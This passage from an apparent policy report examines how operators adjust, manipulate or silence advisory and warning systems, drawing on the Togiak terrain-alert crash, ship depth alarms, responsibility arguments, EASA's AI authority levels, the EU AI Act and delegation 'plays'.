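### Signs of manipulation

A company that looks for repeated queries will also flag honest operators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 decision in 20 involves manipulation, and that operators run more than two queries in 60% of those cases and in 15% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, the company would flag 30 manipulated ones and about 143 honest ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct. The company would learn more by checking whether operators repeat queries mainly after an inconvenient first answer, as the bank's officers did.

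Counting runs will also miss people who are good at manipulation. At the bank, officers who had used the system heavily in the previous three months made loans that defaulted more often, even after the researchers accounted for the number of attempts on each loan. Berg and colleagues suggest that practised officers needed fewer tries to reach the rating they wanted. Officers who knew a system was storing every attempt might have first worked out on paper which figures would produce that rating.

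Results that cluster just past a limit are another sign. If a diversion tool requires a landing value of at least 0.5, an unusual number of airports at 0.50 or 0.51 and very few at 0.49 would suggest that someone adjusted the inputs. With weights, the limit is the point at which the top airport changes. In the example, A becomes the top airport when the weight on time reaches about 0.66, so a final setting of 0.67 should be checked. An honest operator might try that value while testing the ranking but would be less likely to keep it. The bank's first ratings did not cluster at the cut-off, which fits with officers entering the data normally and altering it only after a rejection.

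The direction of the changes may be the most useful sign of tuning, though it takes many cases to see. Suppose a dispatcher changes the settings in 12 diversions, and 11 of the changes move the airline's base up the ranking. If each change were equally likely to move the base up or down, at least 11 of the 12 would move it up only about 0.3% of the time. An airline with 300 dispatchers should still expect about one of them to get such a result by chance. The changes may also favor the base for a good reason, such as its having the best hospital in the region, so a fair comparison would be with colleagues who handled similar flights. This comparison does not depend on intent, so it could also pick out a dispatcher who sincerely believed every change was for the patient.

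## What happens when operators can silence a warning system?

Terrain warnings in small aircraft and depth alarms on ships use fixed rules written by engineers, not AI. But pilots and ships' officers have long been able to silence or adjust them, so there is evidence from accidents, which trials of newer tools cannot provide.

### The flight to Togiak

On 2 October 2016, a Cessna 208B left the Alaskan village of Quinhagak for Togiak with two pilots and one passenger. About 24 minutes later it hit a steep ridge 10 nautical miles from its destination, killing all three. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the accident in *Collision with Terrain, Hageland Aviation Services, Inc., dba Ravn Connect Flight 3153* (2018). Hageland, the airline, let its pilots fly by sight as low as 500 feet above the ground, which was legal. The aircraft's terrain warning system started alerting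 at 700 feet, except near airports. The Cessna apparently spent most of the flight between 500 and 700 feet above the ground.

The system compares the aircraft's GPS position with a stored map of the terrain and looks ahead along the flight path. It gives a spoken caution about a minute before the aircraft would reach dangerous ground, and tells the pilot to pull up at about 30 seconds. A switch turns off all these alerts, spoken and visual. Honeywell, the manufacturer, intended the switch mainly for airports missing from the system's database. Its guide told pilots not to use the switch in normal operations, but Hageland's pilots used it routinely.

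The NTSB concluded that the crew had probably muted the alerts for most or all of the flight. It could not confirm this, because the crash destroyed the memory chip that would have recorded it. Investigators found the switch in the unmuted position, but its front had broken off and the impact could have moved it. They relied on a simulation, in which the system gave "pull up" warnings almost continuously on the way to the mountains. A crew probably would not have tolerated that when colleagues normally muted the alerts. Another Hageland crew, flying two minutes behind on much the same route, had muted theirs.

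The crew of the aircraft behind turned south to avoid cloud and landed safely. The accident crew continued and probably flew into the cloud. On the path that investigators assumed, an unmuted system would have given a caution 46 seconds before impact and a "pull up" warning 36 seconds before. The aircraft struck the ridge at about 2,300 feet above sea level, near a peak of about 2,500 feet. If the pilots had taken 10 seconds to react to the warning, they would have had 26 seconds to gain the 200 feet needed to reach the peak's height, a climb of about 460 feet per minute.

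The warning times are uncertain because the aircraft's tracker reported its position only every six minutes and sent its last report about four minutes before the crash. A mark on one instrument suggests the aircraft may have been climbing steeply when it hit, so the crew may have seen the ridge at the last moment.

The NTSB mainly blamed the crew's decision to continue into worsening visibility and their failure to escape as soon as they lost sight of the ground. It listed Hageland's tolerance of routine muting as a contributing factor, along with weak training and poor oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

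### Why pilots muted the alerts

Engineers first developed terrain warnings for flights on instruments, as Head (2023) explains in *FAA notice returns attention to TAWS nuisance alerts*. On such a flight, being close to the ground always means something has gone wrong, but a pilot flying by sight under low cloud may be flying low on purpose.

Hageland's chief pilot defended the practice at the NTSB's hearing. She said there was nothing "inherently unsafe" about flying at 500 feet, and that hundreds of other companies had the same minimum. In her view, the standard for the equipment did not match the rules for flying. Pilots could mute the alerts only when they could see that they would not hit anything.

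Her defence is that authority should depend on the situation, and a pilot who can see the hillside knows more than software that relies on a map. The NTSB replied that in this accident and similar ones, the crews crashed after visibility had worsened, when they no longer had the system's full protection. A pilot may be right to mute an alert while the hillside is visible, but it stays muted if the hillside disappears from view ten minutes later.

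Leaving the alerts on would not have been a good solution either. The NTSB cites research showing that people lose confidence in a system that often gives unnecessary warnings, and then disable or ignore it. A crew who had heard "pull up" for much of the flight might not have reacted when the danger was real. So although the simulation shows that a warning would have sounded in time, we don't know whether this crew would have obeyed it.

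Hageland could not change the 700-foot threshold, but it could have made its pilots fly higher. The chief pilot opposed this because low cloud often leaves no room to fly by sight above 700 feet. She also doubted that a higher minimum would make the flights safer.

### A switch that stayed off

Once a pilot muted the alerts, they stayed off until someone pressed the switch again. Hageland had no written policy on when to mute them or turn them back on. One check pilot, who assessed other pilots, turned the alerts back on when she completed the descent checklist, although the checklist did not mention them. She advised others to keep a hand near the switch until they had passed the terrain causing the alert. Another pilot muted the alerts on the approach to an airport missing from the database and did not turn them back on until he was on the ground.

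These habits depend on a pilot remembering to do something later, often while busy. A white lamp stayed lit while the alerts were off, and the chief pilot called it "very, very difficult to ignore". The NTSB was less confident, because pilots who see the lamp on many flights may stop noticing it. Some Alaskan aircraft have no lamp, according to *Meeting of Special Committee 231* (2019), the minutes of an expert committee at RTCA, a US organisation that writes standards for aviation equipment. In those aircraft, the switch's position is the only sign that the alerts are off.

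Alerts muted by one pilot can also stay muted for the next. The same check pilot thought she might once have boarded an aircraft and found the alerts already muted. Honeywell recommended testing the system before every flight, which would have revealed the muting, but Hageland required a test only before the first flight of the day.

After the accident, Hageland added a step to its approach and landing checklist to make sure the alerts were on. This should stop pilots from landing with the system muted and leaving it that way for the next crew. It gives less protection to a crew that flies into cloud before reaching that checklist.

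### Ketchikan and Juneau

A similar accident had happened on 25 June 2015, when a de Havilland Otter on a sightseeing flight hit a mountain near Ketchikan, Alaska. The pilot and all eight passengers died. According to Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck*, investigators found the switch set to mute the alerts. Pilots at the company, Promech Air, and at other Alaskan companies had complained of continuous warnings below 700 feet.

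The RTCA committee watched a replay of the Ketchikan flight, which showed that the system would have given 200 alerts in 10 to 15 minutes, too many for any pilot to treat each one as an emergency. The alerts would have lasted about six and a half minutes in total.

Operators sometimes silence a warning system even when it is not giving unwanted alerts. In July 2015, a Cessna 207 crashed near Juneau with its alerts muted. The committee's co-chair, a Honeywell engineer, saw no sign that the system would have given unnecessary alerts earlier in that flight, so the pilot had no need to mute it. According to the minutes, pilots also often muted the system on the ground before taking off. An unsuitable alert threshold may have started the habit, but pilots who mute the system before every flight also lose its warnings on flights where it would have alerted them only to real danger.

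Using the switch removed a protection, and the fixed threshold gave pilots a strong reason to use it. If regulators had removed only the switch, the Ketchikan pilot would have had to fly through minutes of false warnings. Lowering only the threshold might not have stopped pilots who were used to muting the warnings.

### What regulators have done since

The NTSB made three recommendations to the FAA about these alerts. They address the threshold, the pilots' procedures and the switch.

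| Recommendation | What the NTSB asked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A-17-35 (2017) | Effective warnings with fewer unnecessary alerts for single-engine commercial aircraft that often fly low | Permission in 2020 for some Alaskan companies to use a less sensitive system |
| A-18-14 (2018) | Work with companies to reduce the risks and agree when pilots should test, mute and restore the alerts | A non-binding notice in 2023 |
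| A-18-15 (2018) | A change to the equipment standard so that muted alerts do not stay off indefinitely | Still under discussion in September 2024 |

Before the NTSB finished its Togiak report, a 2017 standard had already lowered the threshold from 700 to 500 feet for Class B equipment, the class in the Togiak aircraft. However, the standard applied only to new models, and many companies had owned their systems for years. According to the RTCA minutes, the committee had based the new figure on the design of instrument procedures, not on how Alaskan pilots fly. Some unwanted alerts would therefore remain.

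The Alaska Air Carriers Association asked for a different solution: permission to install Class C equipment, which is normally meant for smaller aircraft (FAA, 2019). Under the 2017 standard, Class C alerts start at 200 feet in cruise instead of 500. The FAA agreed in 2020 for nine companies, on condition that the equipment included a terrain display. According to Aviation Week, the FAA said this kept the necessary level of safety while reducing unwanted alerts.

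The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS) Nuisance Alerts*, published on 23 March 2023, warns companies that constant alerts can be distracting and that routine muting can lead to complacency. It asks them to check that their training covers the switch. The notice has no legal force, and Head points out that it doesn't say what good procedures would be. The FAA had told the NTSB in 2021 that it was finishing a safety alert on the subject, due in mid-2022, but it never published the alert.

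The switch that silences the alerts has proved hardest to change. According to minutes of an April 2024 meeting (RTCA, 2024), the FAA's Richard Adler asked the committee to require that the alerts have some way of turning back on automatically. He said the FAA would probably add the requirement to its own standard if the committee did not. He also warned that restoring the alerts only at power-up would not be enough, because some pilots had muted them at the start of a flight and crashed later in that flight.

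In September 2024, more than six years after the recommendation, RTCA's *Terms of Reference Terrain Awareness Warning System (TAWS) SC-231* (2024) required the committee to consider whether such a change was appropriate. The committee's first task was an internal report on possible changes, due in September 2025. Any new standard would come later.

Cost is one obstacle, since new software can be too expensive for companies with older equipment. In 2019 the committee discussed a cheaper remedy, a mechanical switch with a timer that would restore the alerts after a few minutes. A representative of one manufacturer objected that pilots would press the switch again every time the timer ran out. Adler thought a timer still had some value if other changes reduced the number of unwanted alerts.

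### Would an adjustable threshold be safer than a switch?

The Togiak crew could choose between alerts at 700 feet and no alerts. A 500-foot threshold or a less sensitive mode would have given them a third option. They were probably flying at 500 to 700 feet, so that option would have removed many of the unwanted alerts but could still have warned them of a ridge directly ahead. A safety group that had studied similar crashes thought less sensitive Class C settings could have helped in conditions like those at Togiak.

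Helicopter terrain warning systems already have a "reduced protection" mode, and pilots can acknowledge one alert without turning off the rest. Some members of the RTCA committee favoured a low-sensitivity mode over muting for aeroplanes too, because pilots now have the least protection when flying low in dangerous terrain.

A lower threshold would have helped much less at Ketchikan. When the committee replayed that flight with Class C settings, the number of alerts fell only from 200 to 160. The aircraft was flying through a canyon with higher ground on both sides, so a system that looks ahead would keep detecting a mountainside, however little clearance it required below the aircraft. The replay used an older version of the Class C standard, but the committee expected frequent alerts even with the newest one.

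Letting pilots choose any threshold could also let them effectively turn the warning off. One committee member suggested adding a simple alert that sounds when the aircraft drops below a set height, such as 100 or 200 feet. An NTSB representative replied that, in the crashes he had investigated, pilots had typically set a similar alert to 0 feet. The co-chair had heard from helicopter companies that their pilots often set height alerts so close to zero that they no longer worked. An alert set to zero is arguably worse than a muted one if no lamp shows that the alert is no longer protecting the aircraft.

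This evidence favours a less sensitive mode with a lower limit that the pilot cannot change over a switch or a free choice of height. But it comes from committee members' experience and a replay of one flight, and nobody compared crash rates across the designs.

The committee also faced pressure to make some alerts more sensitive. In May 2022, an Airbus A320 flew dangerously low on its approach to Paris, and the European regulator wanted the system to catch such errors sooner. Under the existing standard, an aircraft flying 280 feet below the normal approach path might get no alert until it was less than 100 feet above the runway. The Alaskan pilots muted a different alert, but as in the runway example, no single threshold suits every flight, because a setting quiet enough for a sightseeing flight may be too quiet for an airliner.

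### Depth alarms at sea

Ships' officers have been able to adjust an alarm threshold for years. Large ships navigate with an electronic chart system that shows their position and sounds an alarm if they are about to enter shallow water. The officer chooses a depth, called the safety contour, and how far ahead the system should look. Letting the officer choose the depth is sensible because a loaded tanker needs deeper water than an empty one.

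The setting has a complication that resembles the mismatch in Alaska. If the chart has no contour at the chosen depth, the system uses the next deeper one. Suppose a ship needs 11 metres of water and the chart has contours at 5, 10 and 20 metres. If an officer enters 11, the alarm sounds at the 20-metre contour, even where the water is 15 metres deep and safe. Entering 10 stops those alarms but lets the ship enter water between 10 and 11 metres deep, which is slightly too shallow, before an alarm sounds. Entering 5 leaves the alarm on but almost useless, because it sounds only at the 5-metre contour.

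Several such failures combined when the chemical tanker *Ovit* ran aground on the Varne Bank in the Dover Strait on 18 September 2013. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that an inexperienced junior officer had planned a route over the bank and that the captain had not checked it. The officers had entered unsuitable settings in the chart system, and its audible alarm did not work. The officer on watch took 19 minutes to realise that the ship was aground.

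Better settings might not have prevented the *Ovit* accident, since a silent alarm can go unnoticed whatever depth triggers it. The officers also could not use the system effectively, despite their training on it. Still, the accident shows that people who can adjust a threshold may not set it well.

*Application and Usability of ECDIS* (2021), a later study by British and Danish investigators, examined how officers use these systems on ordinary voyages. Officers reported frequent alarms that gave little useful information, and some officers had silenced or disabled the alarms. They were therefore still tempted to turn the alarm off even though they could adjust its threshold. Because the study did not start from accidents, it shows that the habit also exists on ships that have not run aground.

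### What accident reports leave out

Aviation Week lists five crashes in Alaska between 2010 and 2016 in which the pilots had muted the terrain warnings (only probably, in the Togiak crash). The list alone is limited evidence that muting is dangerous, because muting was common. At the 2019 meeting, the NTSB representative cited figures for Alaskan companies showing that pilots had muted the alerts for about 9,000 of 11,000 flight hours, or 82% of the time.

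If muting had no effect on safety, about 82% of crashes would still happen with the alerts muted. The chance of this happening in all of five crashes is 0.82⁵, or about 37%. These five were on the list because of the muting, so even that calculation overstates their value as evidence. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how many aircraft with working alerts also hit the ground, and how many hours such aircraft flew.

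Even with those numbers, comparing crash rates with and without muted alerts could mislead. Pilots mute the alerts most when they fly low, often under cloud and between mountains. Such flights are more dangerous with or without a warning system, so a higher crash rate with muted alerts could come from the flying conditions. The stronger argument against muting is that, at Togiak, a warning would probably have sounded in time to climb if the alerts had not been muted.

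Accident reports rarely include the flights on which muting did no harm. The NTSB's report includes the crew flying behind the Togiak aircraft only because their colleagues crashed. The crew behind muted their alerts, saw the cloud, turned away and landed. One of them could not remember when they had turned the alerts back on. After the accident, Hageland asked its pilots to report each time they muted the system. It received hundreds of reports but had not yet decided how to use them.

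Muting an alert may sometimes help a pilot concentrate or hear the radio, and obeying one can occasionally be harmful. Head describes a 2013 crash in which the pilot of an air ambulance helicopter, probably responding to an obstacle alert, climbed into cloud and lost control. Investigators can sometimes identify an alert that contributed to a crash, but if a pilot avoids a crash by ignoring or muting an alert, there is no crash to investigate.

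The benefits of leaving alerts on are just as hard to count. The NTSB (2018) credited terrain warning systems with saving "countless lives" when it opened its meeting on the Togiak accident. That is believable, but investigators seldom examine flights in which a pilot heard a warning, climbed and landed safely.

Companies could fill part of this gap by replaying ordinary flights the way the committee replayed the Ketchikan flight. From records of flight paths and of when pilots muted the system, they could count how many alerts each crew missed and how many of those came before a real danger. Rerunning the same flights with a lower threshold would show which alerts pilots could safely do without, but not how pilots would have reacted to the rest.

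## Must those who answer for a decision control the system that advises them?

Hageland's chief pilot defended the muting switch by pointing to what pilots can see from the cockpit. Another defence applies to any kind of setting: pilots answer for the flight, so they should control the equipment that advises them. For a diversion tool, the argument runs like this:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they can control it.
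2. The pilot in command is responsible for where the aircraft lands.
3. So the pilot must be able to control where it lands.
4. The tool's settings influence where it lands.
5. So the pilot must be able to control the settings.

The argument's weak point is its final step, because people can control a decision without controlling everything that influences it. A captain with a sick passenger may ask a doctor on the ground for advice. The captain can't change how the doctor weighs chest pain against the patient's age, but can ask questions, get a second opinion or ignore the advice. Few people would say that the captain's lack of control over the doctor's reasoning makes the captain any less responsible for the decision to land.

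A defender of adjustable settings might reply that a doctor takes account of what the captain reports, while a tool with locked weights may not. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), gives this reply some support. In their account, people control a system if it responds to the reasons that matter to them, and if at least one person who designs or uses it understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for its effects. A ranking that stays the same after the patient's heart stops does not respond to a reason that matters. But the pilot can override it, so the pilot and the tool together meet the first condition. The paper is mainly about autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, where there may be nobody to override the system.

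Even if a pilot did lack control, that would not mean the pilot should get more, because the law could instead place more of the responsibility on whoever chose the settings.

### When a pilot can't really say no

The power to reject advice does little for a pilot who lacks the time, a reason to doubt it or an alternative. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong argues that a person can be formally responsible for an outcome without the time, information or technical means to control it.

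Suppose a pilot has six minutes to choose an airport and needs three minutes to check each one by hand. If the software ranks ten airports, the pilot can check two and has to trust it about the other eight. Sliders for adjusting the ranking would not help much, because the pilot would need to check the new ranking too.

Opacity is a better reason to give the pilot access to the settings, but mainly to see them rather than change them. A pilot who sees only a name and a score can't tell whether the software has taken the patient's condition into account. Showing the factors and their weights would solve most of that problem. In *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era*, Pechlivanis, Ziakkas and colleagues (2026) consider a pilot who flies with an AI assistant and has no colleague to notice a mistake. They want pilots to be able to question recommendations and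 understand the assumptions behind them, but they don't call for letting pilots change the system's priorities. They also cite earlier tests in which carefully structured requests to an assistant raised the average score for task success from 2.8 to 4.6, so some of a pilot's control may depend on training in how to phrase requests.

Thresholds are different, because operators cannot reject an alert that a threshold has kept from sounding. In NASA's 2018 outline, thresholds also determined which routes the software could fly without approval. Someone who will be responsible for such a route has a strong claim to know where the thresholds are and who set them, and perhaps to help set them beforehand. That would still give them less control than changing the thresholds in flight, which is roughly what the Alaskan pilots could do with their switch.

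### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes what can happen when the person held responsible for a system has little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, but this protects the system and its makers at the person's expense.

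One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the command to close, so the operators believed it was shut. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that public accounts of both accidents focused on human error and paid too little attention to how the systems had made failure likely.

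Elish chose famous accidents and studied how people explained them, so the study shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. Official investigators of both accidents also found faults in design and training. Holding operators responsible has some value, since people who must answer for their accuracy tend to check automated advice more carefully.

The Air France crew had full manual control and could have recovered by lowering the nose early enough, but they did not understand what the aircraft was doing. A pilot who can move a slider but can't predict its effect is in a similar position, because the slider adds more to their responsibility than to their power over the result.

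### Settings that shift the blame

A maker could even offer settings partly to shift blame to the people who use them. In the worked example with airports A, B and C, a moderate increase in the weight on time put C, which has a short, wet runway, at the top, because the software took part of the extra weight from landing safety. If an aircraft ran off the end of that runway, the log would record that the pilot had changed the settings and that the software had ranked the airports accordingly, but not that the maker had decided where the extra weight came from.

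Every setting adds a human action that someone can later call the cause of an accident. The maker's lawyers can use the log of those actions even if the maker never planned for this. In its findings on the cause of the Togiak crash, the NTSB mentioned the routine muting of alerts but not Honeywell, which had built the system to the regulator's standard.

Dividing the responsibility according to who chose what would be fairer. The maker should answer for the default, the range of each slider and the way one weight affects another. The airline should answer for its presets and training, and the pilot for changes whose effects the pilot could reasonably have foreseen. For this, investigators would need what Yi's essay calls for, a record of who defined the system's priorities, who approved them and who had the power to change them.

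### What the law gives pilots and dispatchers

In the United States, federal aviation regulations (14 CFR 91.3) make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as necessary, and must explain this in writing if the FAA asks.

On scheduled airline flights, section 121.533 makes the captain and the dispatcher jointly responsible for planning and releasing the flight. The dispatcher then monitors the flight and must cancel or replan it if either of them thinks it can't continue safely. In the air, the captain is in command. If the dispatcher learns of an emergency that needs an immediate decision, section 121.557 requires the dispatcher to tell the captain, find out what the captain decides and have it recorded. The dispatcher may act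 alone only when unable to reach the captain.

The argument that whoever answers for a decision must control the settings is harder to defend when people share responsibility. A captain and a dispatcher can each refuse to release a flight, but they can't both have the final say over the same weight in a ranking. If responsibility required control of the settings, they would need separate copies of the tool and a rule for choosing between the results.

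The law also limits which priorities a captain may set. If an engine fails on a two-engined airliner, section 121.565 requires the captain to land at the nearest suitable airport in flying time. A captain who flew past a suitable airport to reach one with better maintenance facilities would probably break this rule, unless the emergency justified it. A diversion tool should therefore treat the rule as a constraint in that situation, rather than as one factor among several.

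European rules give the pilot in command similar authority. The common rules of the air give the pilot the final say over the aircraft. The EU's rules for airlines make the captain responsible for its operation and safety, and let the captain depart from procedure in an emergency. These rules also make the airline responsible for overall control of its flights, but they don't make dispatchers jointly responsible, as American rules do. At sea, the SOLAS convention on ship safety forbids owners and companies to stop a captain from making any decision the captain judges necessary for safety.

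These rules protect people's authority to make the decision, but none of them in itself gives anyone the right to change a tool's settings. Pilots have long had final authority over aircraft with features they can't alter. The pilot in command has the same legal authority on an Airbus fly-by-wire airliner as on a Boeing 777, though the two limit banking differently. In normal operation, the Airbus won't bank beyond 67 degrees, however far the pilot pushes the sidestick. On the 777, a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed the bank limit.

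### The same words from unions and manufacturers

Pilots' unions insist on final authority, but in the statements below they don't ask for adjustable weights. The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union in North America, writes in *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) that "pilots remain responsible for the safety of the aircraft and its occupants" despite automation. The union was arguing against flying airliners with one pilot, which would also cost its members jobs. It adds that pilots often step in during a flight because the automation isn't doing its task well, and that no reporting system counts how often this happens.

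The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots in Europe, goes further. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the European proposals, it demands that people remain "the sole decision-making authority, with full oversight and ultimate responsibility". It considers systems unsuitable if nobody can follow how they reach decisions, and wants regulators to certify AI to the same standards as any other aircraft system. That last demand is harder to meet if pilots can adjust the system freely, because a tool with countless possible settings is harder to certify than one with a few fixed modes.

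Manufacturers use almost the same language. A 1996 FAA report on modern flight decks lists "The pilot is the final authority for the operation of the airplane" among Boeing's design principles. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, quotes Kairós Aeroespacial, which is developing an assistant that helps crews compare options, as saying "The pilot remains the decision-maker." A union that says this is claiming authority for its members, but a company that says it about its own product may also be limiting its responsibility for what happens next. Pilots who want the authority without all of the blame would need the manufacturer to state what it is responsible for, too.

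### Europe's levels of AI authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has made the most detailed official attempt to define authority over AI in aviation. Its March 2024 concept paper defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval, and sorts machine-learning systems into levels.

| Level | What the system does | Authority of the person using it |
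|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the person choose what to do | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts while the person directs it and can check every decision | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts partly on its own, sharing tasks with the person | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and the person steps in after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | Not applicable |

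The agency gives an assistant that suggests the best diversion as an example of Level 1B, so its user counts as having full authority even if the system shows only some of the possible options. A pilot could therefore have full authority under the definition while choosing from three airports that the system selected using weights set by someone else, because the definition covers the final choice but not the settings that shaped it.

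The paper comes close to the subject in a few places. It says that an explanation might include the weight given to each factor, and that pilots should be able to choose how detailed the explanations are if the system can be customised. For Level 2B, it mentions letting "operators" tailor the system to their needs, but in European aviation law an operator is usually the airline. The paper suggests that airlines could tell pilots about such changes before a flight. The airline would then have more control than the pilot over the recommendations, though the pilot could adjust how they are explained.

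Pilots should also be able to influence a Level 2B system by rejecting a proposal, giving it arguments to take into account or asking it to correct its assessment of the situation. For example, a pilot could tell it that the patient had stopped breathing and expect a new suggestion without adjusting any weights. EASA also wants such a system to detect poor decisions by the pilot in urgent situations and warn about them.

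The agency is now turning this guidance into rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, came out in November 2025 and sets general standards for trustworthy AI. Ryan reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation. According to EASA, the work may affect several sets of rules, including those for pilot licences, air traffic management and aerodromes. In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft of a new concept paper that adds Level 3 systems, and took comments until 12 August.

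The agency's public descriptions of the proposal mention limits on change but not a right for pilots to adjust settings. Halldale reports that the agency would not let safety-related AI keep learning in service and would require makers to introduce updates through a controlled and documented process. The restriction on learning would not ban a slider that only reweights a fixed model's outputs, but the maker would still have to show that the system performs as intended when pilots use the slider.

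In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests asking applicants whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, and how they have dealt with alerts, explanations, override and training. This is much the same as asking whether a pilot can really reject the tool's advice. A tool with locked weights could pass this test if pilots had the time and information to reject its advice, and letting them adjust many settings would not guarantee a pass.

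### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also defines oversight mainly as the power to understand a system and reject its output. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and the courts. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. The article does not require makers to let those people change weights or thresholds.

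Article 26 sets out the duties of a "deployer", meaning a person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. For a tool used at work, this is normally the company, not the employee using it. The company must follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that punished the person overseeing the system for every override would struggle to show that this person had the necessary authority.

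These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

For aircraft, the Act works mainly through aviation law. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation to require the European Commission to take Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components. EASA says NPA 2025-07 is its response to that section. Article 14 is in Section 2, and *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of agency slides by Waller, links it to EASA's own objectives. Articles 25 and 26 are in Section 3, so they don't apply in the cockpit by this route. When an airline must comply with new rules for a diversion tool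 therefore depends on when the aviation rules take effect, not on the 2027 and 2028 dates.

Some diversion tools may not count as AI under the Act, whose introduction excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A weighted sum whose weights engineers chose may fall under that exclusion, even though it raises the same questions about control as a system that has learned from data.

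### When a new setting becomes a modification

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that uses a high-risk system takes on the legal duties of its provider if it makes a "substantial modification" to the system. The provider is the organisation responsible for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The original provider loses that role for the modified system but must still cooperate and supply information. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the requirements. A change to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system also counts.

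Whether the maker planned for a change matters more than the size of the change. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system with ratings from 1 to 24, and the maker has assessed cut-offs from 9 to 14. If the bank moves the cut-off from 14 to 11, it is using the system as the maker intended. If it finds a way to set the cut-off at 18, it has made a change the maker did not plan for, and it may become the provider if the system no longer meets the Act's requirements, such as those for accuracy. If it uses the ratings to screen job applicants, it has changed the system's purpose.

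Makers can therefore influence who bears the legal duties. Declaring a narrow range leaves customers with more ways to become providers by accident, while declaring a wide one requires the maker to show that the system meets the requirements throughout it, which gets harder with each adjustable setting. If the maker declares a narrow range but builds a slider that goes beyond it, an employee who moves the slider too far could unknowingly make the employer a provider.

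The EU's new product liability directive applies a similar idea to compensation claims, and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can be liable as if they had made it. A manufacturer that offers a slider would find it hard to argue that moving the slider within its range was such a modification, because it planned for that use. The manufacturer could still argue that the product was not defective and that the pilot used it badly.

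Aviation had a way to handle adjustable software long before the AI Act. DO-178C, the RTCA standard that makers of certified aircraft software normally follow, includes a category called "user-modifiable software". The maker defines which parts an airline may change, and within what limits, and shows that these changes cannot affect the protected parts. The airline can then make changes within those limits without going back to the regulator. Tablet applications, such as DLR's diversion assistant, come under separate rules for electronic flight bags, which make the airline more responsible for showing that its crews can use the applications safely.

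## Which limits keep useful control and reduce error and misuse?

The rules for user-modifiable software let the maker decide what an airline may change and by how much. A diversion tool raises the same question of what the dispatcher and the pilot may change. Designers can allow some changes without making every setting adjustable, and each way of limiting changes addresses a different failure.

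### Presets as plays

A preset saves the operator from inventing weights under pressure and using a combination that nobody has tested. *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007), the main statement of the idea, compares presets to a sports team's playbook. The person and the software share a model that breaks each task into smaller ones. The person can delegate a whole task by naming it or specify one of its parts.

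Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, uses the "Hail Mary" pass in American football as an example. Many players run far down the field, and the quarterback throws the ball to one of them. The name of the play sets the goal and rules out some methods, such as running with the ball, but the players still choose their own paths. If there is time, the captain can tell four of them exactly where to run. These instructions take longer than calling the play, which is almost instant, but they give more control over the result.

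In Brandt and colleagues' version of the ACFP, an operator who has only ten seconds can select the preset Medical Emergency play and get a tested ranking. An operator who has five minutes can then adjust that ranking with sliders.

The evidence that plays help comes mostly from simulated robots and drones. In *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005), Parasuraman and colleagues had people supervise up to eight robots trying to capture an opponent's flag. People did best when they could use both plays and direct control of the robots' routes, though their workload rose slightly. In another of the paper's three experiments, people performed better with flexible interfaces than with restricted ones when supervising four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight. People supervising eight may have had no time to use the extra options.

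*Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) compared plays with manual control and with a set of camera tools. A play could send simulated drones to watch a building, patrol a road or prepare an attack, but a person still had to fire. The participants were 12 men aged 19 to 25 who played video games for at least ten hours a week and had no piloting experience. They worked in pairs that shared three or five drones, and everyone used all three methods. They had to mark civilian vehicles, track military ones, attack any that acquired a gun and answer chat messages.

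| Measure | Plays | Manual control | Camera tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, as a share of the maximum | 66% | 62% | 48% |
| Civilian vehicles marked correctly | 66% | 58% | 60% |
| Average time to attack an armed vehicle in the city | 33 seconds | 65 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Chat messages answered | 55% | 64% | 54% |

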